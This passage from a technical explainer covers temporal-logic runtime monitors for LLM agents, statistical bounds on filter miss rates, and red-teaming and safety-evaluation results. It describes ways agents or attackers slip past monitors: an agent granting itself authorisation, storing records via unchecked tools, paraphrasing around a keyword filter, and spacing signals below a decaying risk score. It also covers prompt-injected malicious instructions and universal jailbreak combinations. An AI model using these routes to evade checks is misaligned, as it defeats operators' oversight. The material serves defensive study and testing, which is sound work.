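| 7 | Nothing | undecided | violated | undecided |
| 8 | The operator contains the second breach | undecided | violated | undecided |
| 9 | The service releases an unsafe output | violated | violated | undecided |

The breach rule is violated at step 7, when the deadline for the second breach passes, and the late response at step 8 can't undo the violation. The rule against unsafe outputs is violated at step 9. Neither rule could have been permanently satisfied before it was violated, because a later unsafe output or uncontained breach was always possible.

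The rule about requests stays undecided forever. The second request has waited four steps, but an answer could still come at step 10 or step 10,000. Even if the service had answered every request so far, it could leave the next one unanswered.

"Undecided" is therefore the normal verdict for a system working properly, and an operator shouldn't treat it as a reason to refuse. All three rules were undecided before the first event, so a service that refused on every undecided verdict would never answer. The six rules that Eslamimehr writes in this logic all say that something must always hold, with at most a deadline added. None of them can be finally satisfied, so for these rules "undecided" means "no violation so far".

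### Which rules a monitor can decide

Rules like the first two in the table are called safety properties. If a trace violates one, some finite part of the trace proves the violation. The rule about requests is a liveness property, which no finite trace can refute. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) uses this same rule as its example of one that never gets a final verdict.

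Some rules can be permanently satisfied or permanently violated partway through a conversation. For example, "the agent sends nothing outside until a manager approves" is permanently satisfied if the manager approves before the agent sends anything, and permanently violated if the agent sends something first.

Researchers call a finite trace good if it proves that the rule holds, bad if it proves a violation, and ugly if no further events could prove either. A rule is monitorable if it has no ugly traces. For the rule about requests, every trace is ugly. While the agent waits for the manager, the trace is undecided but not ugly, because approval or an early message would show whether the rule holds.

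A rule can be monitorable even if its monitor can't detect every violation. Suppose an operator combines two rules from the table into "the service never releases an unsafe output and eventually answers every request". The combined rule is monitorable because an unsafe output could violate it at any time, but its monitor would never report a request that the service ignored.

The practical fix is to replace "eventually" with a deadline. "The service answers every request within 24 hours" is a safety property, and a monitor can detect the first late answer. SAGE sets such a deadline for stored user data, which the system must delete within a set time unless someone renews the permission to keep it.

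Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart also proposed a version with four verdicts, which splits "undecided" into "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated". The monitor evaluates the rule as if the trace had just ended, so an open request gives "presumably violated" until the service answers, when the verdict changes to "presumably satisfied". This is useful for flagging requests that are still unanswered, but the presumed verdicts can be arbitrary. Amjad and colleagues discuss a flashing lamp with the rule that it must be on infinitely often. The verdict is "presumably satisfied" if the trace ends while the lamp is on and "presumably violated" if it ends one step later, although the lamp is working correctly.

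### How to build a monitor

A monitor can't check infinitely many continuations one by one, so a program builds it in advance from two automata. An automaton is a machine that has a finite number of states and moves between them as it reads events.

1. Translate the rule into an automaton that accepts exactly the infinite traces that satisfy it, and translate the rule's negation into another.
2. In each automaton, mark a state as live if at least one accepted continuation starts there.
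3. Run both automata on the trace. If the rule's automaton can no longer be in a live state, no continuation satisfies the rule, so the verdict is "violated". If the negation's automaton can no longer be in a live state, the verdict is "satisfied". If both still can, it is "undecided".
4. Combine the two automata into a single machine that is always in exactly one state, and merge states that lead to the same verdicts.

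The machine for the rule against unsafe outputs has two states. It starts in "undecided" and moves to "violated" at the first unsafe output. The machine for the breach rule with a two-step deadline needs four states: no open breach, two steps left, one step left, and violated. The machine for the rule about requests shrinks to a single state that always gives "undecided", so a designer can tell before deployment that this monitor would be useless.

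The machine's size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the rule (the exponent grows exponentially), though short rules usually cause no trouble. The last step in building the machine merges all equivalent states, so no smaller machine gives the same verdicts. Once built, the machine processes each event in a single step.

Another technique, formula progression, rewrites the rule after each event instead of building the machine in advance. After a breach, the breach rule becomes "contain this breach within the next two steps, and keep to the original rule". If nothing happens, it becomes "contain this breach at the next step, and keep to the original rule". If nothing happens again, it becomes "false". Amjad and colleagues proved that this gives the same verdicts as the definition if the program recognises every formula that has become necessarily true or false. Simple programs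 sometimes fail to recognise these formulas, and the rewritten rule can grow very long.

Separate monitors can also miss contradictions between rules that a joint monitor would find. Suppose one rule requires the operator to delete a log eventually, and another forbids ever deleting it. Each rule alone is undecided at the start, but a monitor for both rules reports a violation before the first event, because no sequence of events can satisfy both. Building a joint monitor is therefore a good way to check the rules for contradictions, even if the operator then runs separate ones.

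### Errors in the labels

A monitor applies exact logic to statements that come from detectors. For example, a monitor for "the service never releases an unsafe output" reports a violation when a detector labels an output unsafe, so it is only as accurate as that detector.

Suppose the detector misses 5% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe ones. After one unsafe output, there is a 5% chance that the verdict is still "undecided". If false alarms are independent, there is a 63% chance that the verdict is "violated" after 1,000 safe outputs. That verdict is final in the logic, so after one false alarm it stays "violated" for the rest of the trace. If a reviewer finds that a label was wrong, the operator has to correct the trace and rerun the monitor on it.

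A statement's role in a rule determines whether missing it or falsely detecting it is dangerous. Under the breach rule, missing a breach hides a violation, and so does falsely reporting that the operator has contained one. An operator setting thresholds for such a rule should make the breach detector sensitive and require strong evidence of containment.

### When observations are missing

Suppose the approval log is offline when an agent sends a confidential document. If the monitor treats the missing record as "no approval", it may report a violation that never happened. If it assumes approval, it may miss a real one. No single default is cautious for every kind of record, because assuming that an unrecorded event didn't happen is cautious for approvals but can hide a violation when the event is a disclosure.

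After the document goes out, a more careful monitor keeps both possible states, "no violation" and "violated", until the log comes back. It reports a violation only if every possible state is a violation. This keeps final verdicts reliable but creates a different kind of "undecided", which only the missing log can settle. This kind gives the operator a reason to act, for example by holding back further documents until the log is available, and the operator should display it separately from the ordinary "undecided".

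The method works only if the monitor receives some sign that a record is missing. Numbering events consecutively exposes lost ones, but not actions that nobody logged. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes this as the typical way run-time monitoring fails, with a verdict that is correct for the recorded trace even though the trace leaves out the failure.

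The order of events can also be uncertain. When several tools run at the same time, the log may list two unrelated actions in either order. Leucker constructs monitors that give the same verdict for every order in which independent events could have occurred, but in the worst case their size grows faster than any fixed number of nested exponentials.

### Rules that look back, and rules for plans

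Many rules for conversations depend only on what has already happened. For example, if an agent may send a document only if a manager has approved it in the last hour, whether the agent has obeyed the rule is settled at the moment of sending. A system can check such a rule before each action and block any action that would break it. TemporalGuard, a framework that Cohen and colleagues presented in 2026, takes this approach to chatbot conversations. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it as using a past-time logic to enforce constraints on the conversation so far.

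*SpecGuard* (October 2026) looks for attacks that span several turns. Its basic statements describe the user's current message, the model's current reply or the history, such as whether an aim from an earlier turn is still active. The system can evaluate statements about the user's message before the model replies. The rules combine basic statements using only the temporal operators "eventually" and "next", and a program turns each rule into a finite-state machine. When a conversation matches a rule, the monitor lists the turns and statements responsible, so a reviewer can check the alarm without rereading the whole conversation.

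*CaMeLoT* applies temporal logic before an agent acts. It extracts requirements from the user's request and checks whether the agent's plan meets them. Since the whole plan is available, such a check can also settle an "eventually" rule. A plan with no step that delivers the answer fails immediately, while a run-time monitor would stay undecided. The check covers only the plan, so the operator still needs a monitor in case events turn out differently.

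### A four-valued monitor for agents

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed recent experiment, described in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*. They monitored simulated agents that organise medical evacuations and military supplies. One monitor checks that data and vehicles go only where they are allowed, another checks timing and prior authorisation, and a third checks the content of texts.

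Each monitor gives one of four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated. The names come from the four-valued logic described earlier, but "presumably" now means that the verdict rests on a fallible text test rather than a definite fact. The verdicts don't need to account for what might happen later, because all the researchers' rules concern the past or the present. The researchers note that a rule such as "the patient must eventually reach a surgeon" would bring back uncertainty about the future, which the system would then need to track separately from uncertainty about the text tests.

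The system takes the worst of the three verdicts. Before carrying out a tool call, it tries the call on a copy of the simulated world and runs the monitors on the result. It carries out the call only if the verdict allows it, so it can stop a sequence at the step that would complete the violation.

For each field, the researchers wrote nine attacks and nine harmless sequences. The results were the same in both fields, but this doesn't count as a replication because the researchers designed the two sets to mirror each other.

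| What checks the calls | Attacks that succeed, of 9 | Harmless sequences refused, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one monitor | 7 | 0 |
| Any two monitors | 3 to 5 | 0 |
| All three, refusing definite violations | 1 | 0 |
| All three, refusing presumed violations too | 0 | 0 |
| A check of each call alone, without memory | 6 | 3 |

The check in the last row has no memory, so it can't tell whether someone authorised a release earlier. It lets most attacks through and still blocks legitimate work. Using only one or two monitors gives poor results partly because the text monitor also labels the records that the other two protect. When the researchers supplied those labels separately, the place and time monitors together still let three attacks through.

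The single attack in the third row involved a record that only the text test had classified as sensitive. The system referred the call to a person instead of refusing it, and the researchers counted this as a success for the attack.

Nine attacks are too few for a precise estimate, since zero successes out of nine is compatible with a true success rate of up to 30%. Kekatos and colleagues therefore generated 400 random variations for each field. The full system missed no attack and refused no harmless sequence, which puts both error rates below about 2% for variations of this kind. The random tests also exposed a bug in an early version, which had refused all 33 harmless sequences of one type because two parts of the program looked up the same authorisation under different names.

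In another test, a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, chose the tool calls. When its input contained a planted malicious instruction, it reached a forbidden state in six of 12 runs without the monitors and in none of 12 with them. But the system refused an average of 4.6 calls per run without a malicious instruction, compared with 2.4 per run with one. A refusal did not necessarily mean a failed mission, because the model could often find another way, but these results show that harmless users may face much of the disruption.

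A larger test used a simple planning program that ignored the rules about releasing records. Without the monitors, it broke a rule in 77% of 400 runs and always delivered the patient's record. With them, it never broke a rule and delivered the record in 85% of runs. In the remaining 60 runs, no permitted facility was within reach, so not delivering the record was correct. The monitors took about five microseconds per event.

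The most useful findings for other systems are the ways an agent could get around the monitors. Three tools could store a record without triggering the check on its location, so an agent could reach a forbidden result even though every rule was correct. The agent could also grant itself the authorisation that a rule required. The researchers fixed both problems. They also added a test that tries every tool that can store a record, and required someone other than the agent to issue each authorisation.

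These results don't show how well the system would detect harmful text in practice. The researchers designed the attacks against their own rules, and the text monitor is a fixed list of words and phrases that an attacker could avoid by paraphrasing. A trained detector could replace the list without changes to the rest of the system, but the detector's misses would still limit the system.

### SAGE's decaying evidence score

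Some warning signs are too weak to count as a violation but matter if they accumulate. SAGE adds them up in a score that fades over time:

Eₜ = ρEₜ₋₁ + wₜrₜ

Here Eₜ is the score after event t, rₜ the risk of that event, wₜ the reliability of the evidence and ρ the share of the old score that remains at each step. The score starts at zero. If no event adds more than 1, the score can't exceed 1 + ρ + ρ² + …, which is 1/(1 − ρ), or 5 if ρ is 0.8.

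After k quiet steps, the score is ρᵏ times its old value. With ρ = 0.8, a score of 3 falls to 0.503 after eight quiet steps and drops below 0.5 on the ninth, to 0.403.

Decay keeps false alarms from accumulating. If harmless messages add 0.02 each on average, 500 of them would bring the score to 10 without decay, and a long enough conversation would reach any threshold. With ρ at 0.8, the score levels off at an average of 0.1. Decay also keeps one ambiguous question from affecting how the system treats a user for the rest of the session.

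Because the score is multiplied by ρ at each step, the monitor can miss warning signs spread over a long conversation. Suppose the threshold for closer checks is 2 and ρ is 0.8. Five signals of 0.6 in a row bring the score to 2.02, but the same signals at every fifth step never bring it above about 0.89. A larger ρ makes spread-out signals easier to detect but protects harmless users less.

| Share kept at each step (ρ) | Quiet steps for a score of 3 to fall below 0.5 | Average score in a long harmless conversation | Highest score from a signal of 0.6 at every fifth step |
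|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 35 | 0.4 | 2.65 |
| 0.99 | 179 | 2.0 | 12.2 |

In this example, ρ = 0.95 works best. The spaced signals cross the threshold on the sixth signal, while harmless conversations stay well below it on average. At 0.99, the average harmless conversation is at the threshold. An operator would have to make this comparison using real conversations. An attacker who can guess ρ can space the signals further apart.

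Two details of the design can also make the score too low. First, it covers a single session, so it restarts at zero when the user starts a new one. This limits how much the system records about a person, but it also hides a harmful project split across several sessions. Second, the formula multiplies each risk by the reliability of the evidence, so a failing detector with a reliability near zero adds almost nothing. The score then falls as if the user had done nothing suspicious, so the operator needs a separate alarm for poor evidence.

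A temporal monitor can record a definite event, such as an attempt to send data without authorisation, in its state and keep that record for the whole trace without storing the text of the conversation. An operator can therefore use the decaying score for weak signals and write a rule for any event that should still count a hundred steps later.

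## How miss rates and bounds are tested

Every bound in the earlier sections depends on a miss rate or an upper limit on one, which an operator can get only by testing. Even a poor detector can get a perfect test result. A detector that misses one harmful request in 100 has about a 60% chance of catching all of the first 50 it receives.

### From test counts to an upper bound

Suppose a detector has a true miss rate p and an operator tests it on n independent harmful requests. The chance that it misses none of them is (1 − p)^n. If it does miss none, the 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance would be exactly 5%:

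upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a filter catches all 30 harmful cases in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 9.5%. With 300 cases and no misses, the bound falls to about 1%. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmful cases without a miss.

Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that 95% confidence in a bound means a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that a detector that passed has a failure rate within the bound also depends on how plausible such a rate was before the test.

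If the detector misses k cases, the upper bound on its miss rate is the rate at which it would have a 5% chance of missing k or fewer. The table shows how many harmful cases the operator needs.

| Miss rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
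| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

The operator has to choose the number of cases in advance, because adding cases after each miss until the bound looks good enough raises the chance of passing a bad detector above 5%.

### What the independence assumption saves

If three detectors miss independently and each has a miss rate of at most 4.64% (the cube root of 0.01%), the product of their miss rates is at most 0.01%. The operator can show that a detector meets the 4.64% limit by testing it on 64 cases without a miss.

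That is enough if the operator decides beforehand to claim 0.01% only when all three detectors pass. If the product of their miss rates is above 0.01%, at least one detector misses more than 4.64%, and that detector has at most a 5% chance of passing. An operator who instead wants to multiply whatever upper bounds the three tests produce needs more cases, because any of the three bounds could be wrong. Dividing the 5% chance of error equally among the bounds raises the requirement to 87 clean cases per detector.

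Either way, a few hundred tests seem to establish as much as 30,000 would, but only because the layers are assumed to miss independently. Without that assumption, 87 requests that the stack handles without a miss show only that its joint miss rate is below 3.4%.

The assumption can also hide a serious fault. Suppose all three detectors miss the same 1% of harmful requests and catch everything else. The joint miss rate is then 1%, which is 100 times the claimed 0.01%. But if the operator tests all three on the same 87 harmful requests, there is a 42% chance that the detectors catch every one.

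Testing the assumption removes the saving in test requests, because the operator would have to test the second detector on requests that the first one misses, and the third on requests that the first two both miss. If the first detector misses 4.64% of harmful requests and the second misses 4.64% of those, collecting 64 requests that both miss takes about 29,700 harmful requests. To establish γ by showing from a sample that a common-cause event affects at most 0.01% of harmful requests, the operator would also need about 30,000 of them.

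### The limits of testing for very rare failures

Engineers faced this problem with airliners long before AI filters existed. A commonly quoted requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that this isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They ask whether anyone could show that a system met the requirement before it went into service.

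They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees a system run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After any failure-free period, the system has even odds of surviving another period of the same length. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion failure-free hours of observation first, which would take about 114,000 years with one copy of the system. Likewise, a filter that has caught 30,000 harmful requests without a miss has about even odds of catching all of the next 30,000.

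Other evidence is of limited help. If a development method has succeeded in all n previous projects, an observer with no prior opinion should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92% after ten successes. Littlewood and Strigini also considered systems made from several different programs. Measuring how far the programs' failures overlap requires observing the whole system for as long as it would take to measure its failure rate directly, and the same is true of a stack of detectors.

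Later authors often credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the two deny having set one and say that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They add that faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical, so the main doubt can become whether the test equipment and the judge of each result are trustworthy. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

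### Conservative Bayesian inference

An operator can use Bayes' rule to combine test results with good evidence about a system from before testing. The usual method requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people can justify one, and an arbitrary choice can make the result too optimistic. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the few statements that the evidence supports. The operator then reports the least favourable result from all the priors that agree with those statements.

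Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to self-driving cars. In their example, an assessor is 90% confident, before any road tests, that a car causes at most 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, a hundredth of the rate for human drivers. The assessor wants to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. The calculation assumes that the death rate can't be below one in 10¹⁵ miles, that it stays constant, and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next.

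With θ for the prior confidence, ε for the target rate, p for the human rate and n for the miles without a death, the lowest possible final confidence is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The worst prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the target rate and the remaining 10% just above the human rate. A car just above the human rate is unsafe by this standard but more likely than any worse car to pass the test. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is safe enough and needs odds of 19 to 1. About 69 million miles without a death are enough to reach 19 to 1, compared with 275 million under the classical method. With 10% prior confidence, the car needs 476 million.

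The same formula applies to a filter. If an operator is 90% confident beforehand that a stack misses at most 0.001% of harmful requests, catching about 8,300 harmful test requests without a miss is enough to show with 95% confidence that it misses at most 0.01%. At 10% prior confidence, about 57,100 are needed. The method therefore saves tests only for an operator who already has strong evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, because engineers can check it by conventional means. In a filter, that might be a fixed rule but hardly a trained classifier. No number of tests without a miss can support a limit stricter than the rate assumed in the prior, which is 0.001% in this example.

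Salako and Zhao dropped the assumption that tests are independent. In their main example, the assessor allows a 5% chance that successive results are positively correlated. As successes accumulate, the assessor's confidence rises at first, then falls towards zero, because a very long run of successes starts to suggest that the tests are too easy or that the grader misses failures. In the most extreme case, one result determines all the others, so a system that fails more than once in 10,000 uses could have almost a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length.

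### Fixed sets, live traffic and adaptive testers

The formulas assume that test cases are a random sample of the requests the filter will later receive. How well a test meets this condition depends on where its cases come from.

A fixed set of harmful requests is best for comparisons, because the operator can run two detectors, or two versions of one detector, on the same cases and see which requests one catches and the other misses. But a bound from a fixed set applies only to the kind of requests the set represents. The bound also does not hold if the developer has used the set to train the detector or adjust its threshold, because the detector may have learned those cases.

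A random sample of live traffic has the right mix of requests and measures the false-alarm rate well, since almost every request is harmless, but it measures misses poorly. If 0.01% of requests are harmful, a sample needs about 300 million requests to include 30,000 harmful ones, and someone has to recognise those that no detector flagged. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 requests that the filter passed and find nothing harmful. The upper bound on the harmful share of passed requests is then 0.03%, three times the share in all traffic. Even with no filter, reviewers would find nothing harmful in 10,000 requests 37% of the time.

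Expert testers are much better at finding misses because they look for weaknesses deliberately. For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations of known attack techniques and another 500 assembled by experts. It called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as biology or cybersecurity. For Grok 4.5, 6% of the random combinations were universal, compared with 77% of the experts'. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2% and 46%. A success rate from random attacks can therefore greatly underestimate what a skilled attacker would achieve.

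For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither search found a universal combination. If the 1,000 random combinations were a uniform sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of combinations that are universal would be 0.3%. FAR.AI's techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 universal ones could still exist. FAR.AI therefore gives a lower limit on the cost of finding one and doesn't call these models secure. A model that fails FAR.AI's minimal standard lacks defences that other companies already use, but a model that passes may still be vulnerable to methods and kinds of harm that the standard doesn't cover.

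The standard doesn't cover fully adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts each attempt based on the model's last response. One success by an adaptive tester proves that a weakness exists, while a failure shows that a given amount of effort wasn't enough to find one. No formula converts that failure into a miss rate, because each attempt depends on the previous ones.

### Repeated answers and grading errors

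A language model can answer the same request differently each time. If it gives a harmful answer to some request 5% of the time, a single test will usually miss the problem, but an attacker who asks ten times has a 40% chance of getting a harmful answer. A tester should therefore send each request several times and report both the average rate of harmful answers and the share of requests that produced at least one.

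Repeated attempts don't count as independent cases. Suppose an operator reaches 30,000 cases by writing 300 requests and rewording each one 100 times. If the filter either catches all versions of a request or misses them all, the test contains only 300 independent cases, and finding no misses gives an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate instead of 0.01%.

Grading errors affect the bound too. If the grader fails to recognise 20% of the misses in a test, the true upper bound is 1/0.8 times the calculated one. The operator then needs about 37,400 clean cases to show a miss rate below 0.01%. This correction works only if the grader's errors are spread evenly over the misses and the grader doesn't tend to overlook the same kinds of content as the detectors.

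A grader can also report misses that didn't happen, which matters when real misses are rare. If a stack lets through 0.01% of 30,000 harmful requests and the grader wrongly reports a miss in 0.1% of the other cases, the results will contain about three real misses and 30 false ones. A person can easily check those 33. Checking the thousands of cases where the grader reported no miss takes far more work, but it is the only way to find the misses it overlooked. The operator also has to count ungraded answers separately, since the grader in the study of seven safeguards mostly refused to grade answers where the attack had succeeded.

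### Updates and retesting

Test results describe one version of a system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states the strict rule that evidence for a reliability claim must come from the same version of the software. An update can fix one weakness and leave or create others. FAR.AI's experts found ten universal combinations for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four fields.

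Test results from an old version are still evidence about a new one if the operator has good reason to think the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues show that even a small doubt about this can require a lot of new testing. Suppose the earlier version of a car has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who is certain that the new version is at least as safe needs no further tests. One who is 99% confident needs the new version to drive about 19 million miles, and one who is 80% confident needs about 170 million.

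Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier work showing that after a failure, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the fix changed nothing than to restart the count from zero. In one example, the assessor wants 99% confidence that software will handle its next 46 tasks correctly. With a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely, this takes 4,602 clean tests. After one failure, the total rises to 9,229, while someone who restarted the count would stop after another 4,602. A conservative Bayesian assessor who accepts only three statements from that prior needs 46,861 clean tests, or 52,320 in total after one failure.

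Retesting also gives a bad detector more chances to pass. If a developer submits 14 equally bad versions and each has a 5% chance of passing a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is 51%. The operator should therefore keep a record of every version tested. The developer can train on the cases a detector missed, but then needs new cases for the next test.

### SAGE's experiment

Eslamimehr ran 84 test cases on ten models (four GPT, four Claude and two Gemini). Thirty-six cases were openly harmful requests from six fields, 18 were harmless requests that looked sensitive, and six depended on context. The other 24 were 12 harmful requests, each in two formats. Each model received each case once, with no tools or earlier conversation, and only the instruction to answer the user's request.

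The 840 calls produced 794 responses and 46 errors. Other language models then graded the responses without information about which model had written them. Two models from other companies were supposed to grade each response, which required 1,588 attempts. Only 449 attempts succeeded. They covered 375 responses, fewer than half of the total, and only 74 of these got two grades. No person checked the grades.

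The harmful-compliance score is zero if the model refuses. Otherwise it ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the harmful content is more specific, usable and convincing. The helpfulness score covers answers to harmless requests, and the redirection score measures whether a refusal offers something safe instead. The overall score gives 45% of the weight to safety on harmful requests, 25% to helpfulness, 15% to redirection and 15% to not refusing harmless requests.

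| Model | Graded responses | Harmful compliance | Helpfulness | Redirection | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.998 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37 | 0 | 0.975 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 37 | 0 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 35 | 0 | 0.903 | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 0.012 | 0.931 | 0.888 | 0.961 |
| GPT-5.5 | 35 | 0.033 | 1.000 | 0.629 | 0.929 |
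| GPT-5 mini | 44 | 0.024 | 0.778 | 0.553 | 0.866 |
| GPT-5 nano | 38 | 0.021 | 0.736 | 0.443 | 0.841 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 have no overall score because none of their responses on chemical and biological risks got a grade. None of the eight models in the table refused a harmless request in the graded sample. The differences in their overall scores come mainly from helpfulness and redirection, and hardly at all from harmful compliance.

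Eslamimehr lists eight pairs of models whose scores differ significantly after correction for the number of comparisons, although he reports seven in his abstract. In all eight, the lower-scoring model is GPT-5 mini or GPT-5 nano. The data don't support ranking the Claude and Gemini models above GPT-5 or GPT-5.5.

The grades are too imprecise to show which models are safer. Before the main test, the three grading models scored 39 examples with known reference scores. The graders' typical error was 0.176 on a scale from 0 to 1, about five times the largest difference in harmful compliance between any two models in the table.

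The zeros are also very weak evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 30 graded responses, some of them to harmless requests. Even if all 30 had been responses to independent harmful requests, a result of zero would give a 95% upper bound of about 9.5%. Eslamimehr himself warns that the test can't estimate the probability of very rare events.

Eslamimehr sent the calls to the models alone, without SAGE's detectors, so the experiment didn't measure any detector's miss rate, the overlap between misses or γ. It therefore can't confirm or refute the bounds on joint misses. The results also leave out any action by the providers' own filters, because Eslamimehr recorded calls that a provider blocked for safety as errors, not refusals.

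He proposes a larger test with 600 harmful requests and 600 matching harmless ones, ten answers per request, multi-turn conversations, tools in a closed environment and expert graders. He would use 40% of the cases to choose which models to compare and keep the other 60% unopened until the analysis was fixed. This would be a much better comparison of models. But even if a model answered all 360 reserved harmful requests safely, the upper bound would be 0.83%. The test also would not measure the stack unless the stack was in place.

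### Checks on SAGE's logic

Eslamimehr also tested his own software on more than 10,000 generated cases, using seven deterministic checks, which give the same result every time. He later added ten more checks. The checks confirm, for example, that the program puts catastrophic risk before convenience and that an expired authorisation blocks a release. The 10,000 cases are inputs to the program's rules, not harmful requests, so they don't count towards the 30,000 harmful requests needed to show a miss rate of 0.01%.

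He checked the control logic with PRISM, a program that computes probabilities over a system's possible states. The nine-state model, with 13 transitions, describes how a request can lead to an answer, a refusal, a review or a disclosure to outsiders. PRISM confirmed that no path in this model leads to disclosure without authorisation. For the eight-state model, with 11 transitions, PRISM showed that a release becomes active only if all requirements hold, that every breach leads directly to containment or a return to an earlier version, and that a release stops when its authorisation expires or its configuration changes.

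These yes-or-no results depend only on which transitions exist, so they hold whatever probabilities the operator assigns to those transitions. They would fail in practice if the real software had a path that the model lacks. The numerical results do depend on the assigned probabilities. PRISM calculates a 2% chance of an unsafe answer because Eslamimehr assumed a 50% chance of reaching one step and a 4% chance of failure there. He calls these numbers illustrative. With an assumed 8% chance of failure, PRISM would have returned 4%.

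### Limits for each kind of harm in the release manifest

SAGE's release manifest, the signed record that authorises a particular version, would list the risk measured in testing and the highest risk the operator will accept for each of the six kinds of harm. A version would be eligible only if every measured risk is within its limit. A good result for fraud therefore couldn't make up for a bad one for cyberattack, as it could if the risks were averaged.

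The manifest also requires a valid signature, an expiry date that has not passed, no unresolved serious findings, and confirmation that access controls, monitoring, rollback, security review and independent approval are in place. It identifies the exact model, instructions, tools and routing. Any material change cancels the approval and requires a new evaluation under the strict rule about software versions.

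Eslamimehr doesn't give a formula for the measured risk. If it were the share of harmful test requests that got through, a version with no misses in five cases would have a measured risk of zero and pass any limit. The 95% upper bound for the same five cases is 45%, which is above any reasonable limit. An operator should therefore put the upper bound in the manifest.

With a limit of 1% for each of the six kinds of harm, a version must catch all of 299 harmful cases of each kind, or 1,794 in total. The operator doesn't have to divide the 5% chance of a wrong pass among the six tests, because a version that exceeds any one limit has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and it must pass all six. With limits of 0.01%, the total is almost 180,000 independent harmful cases, and the operator would need a new set after every material change.
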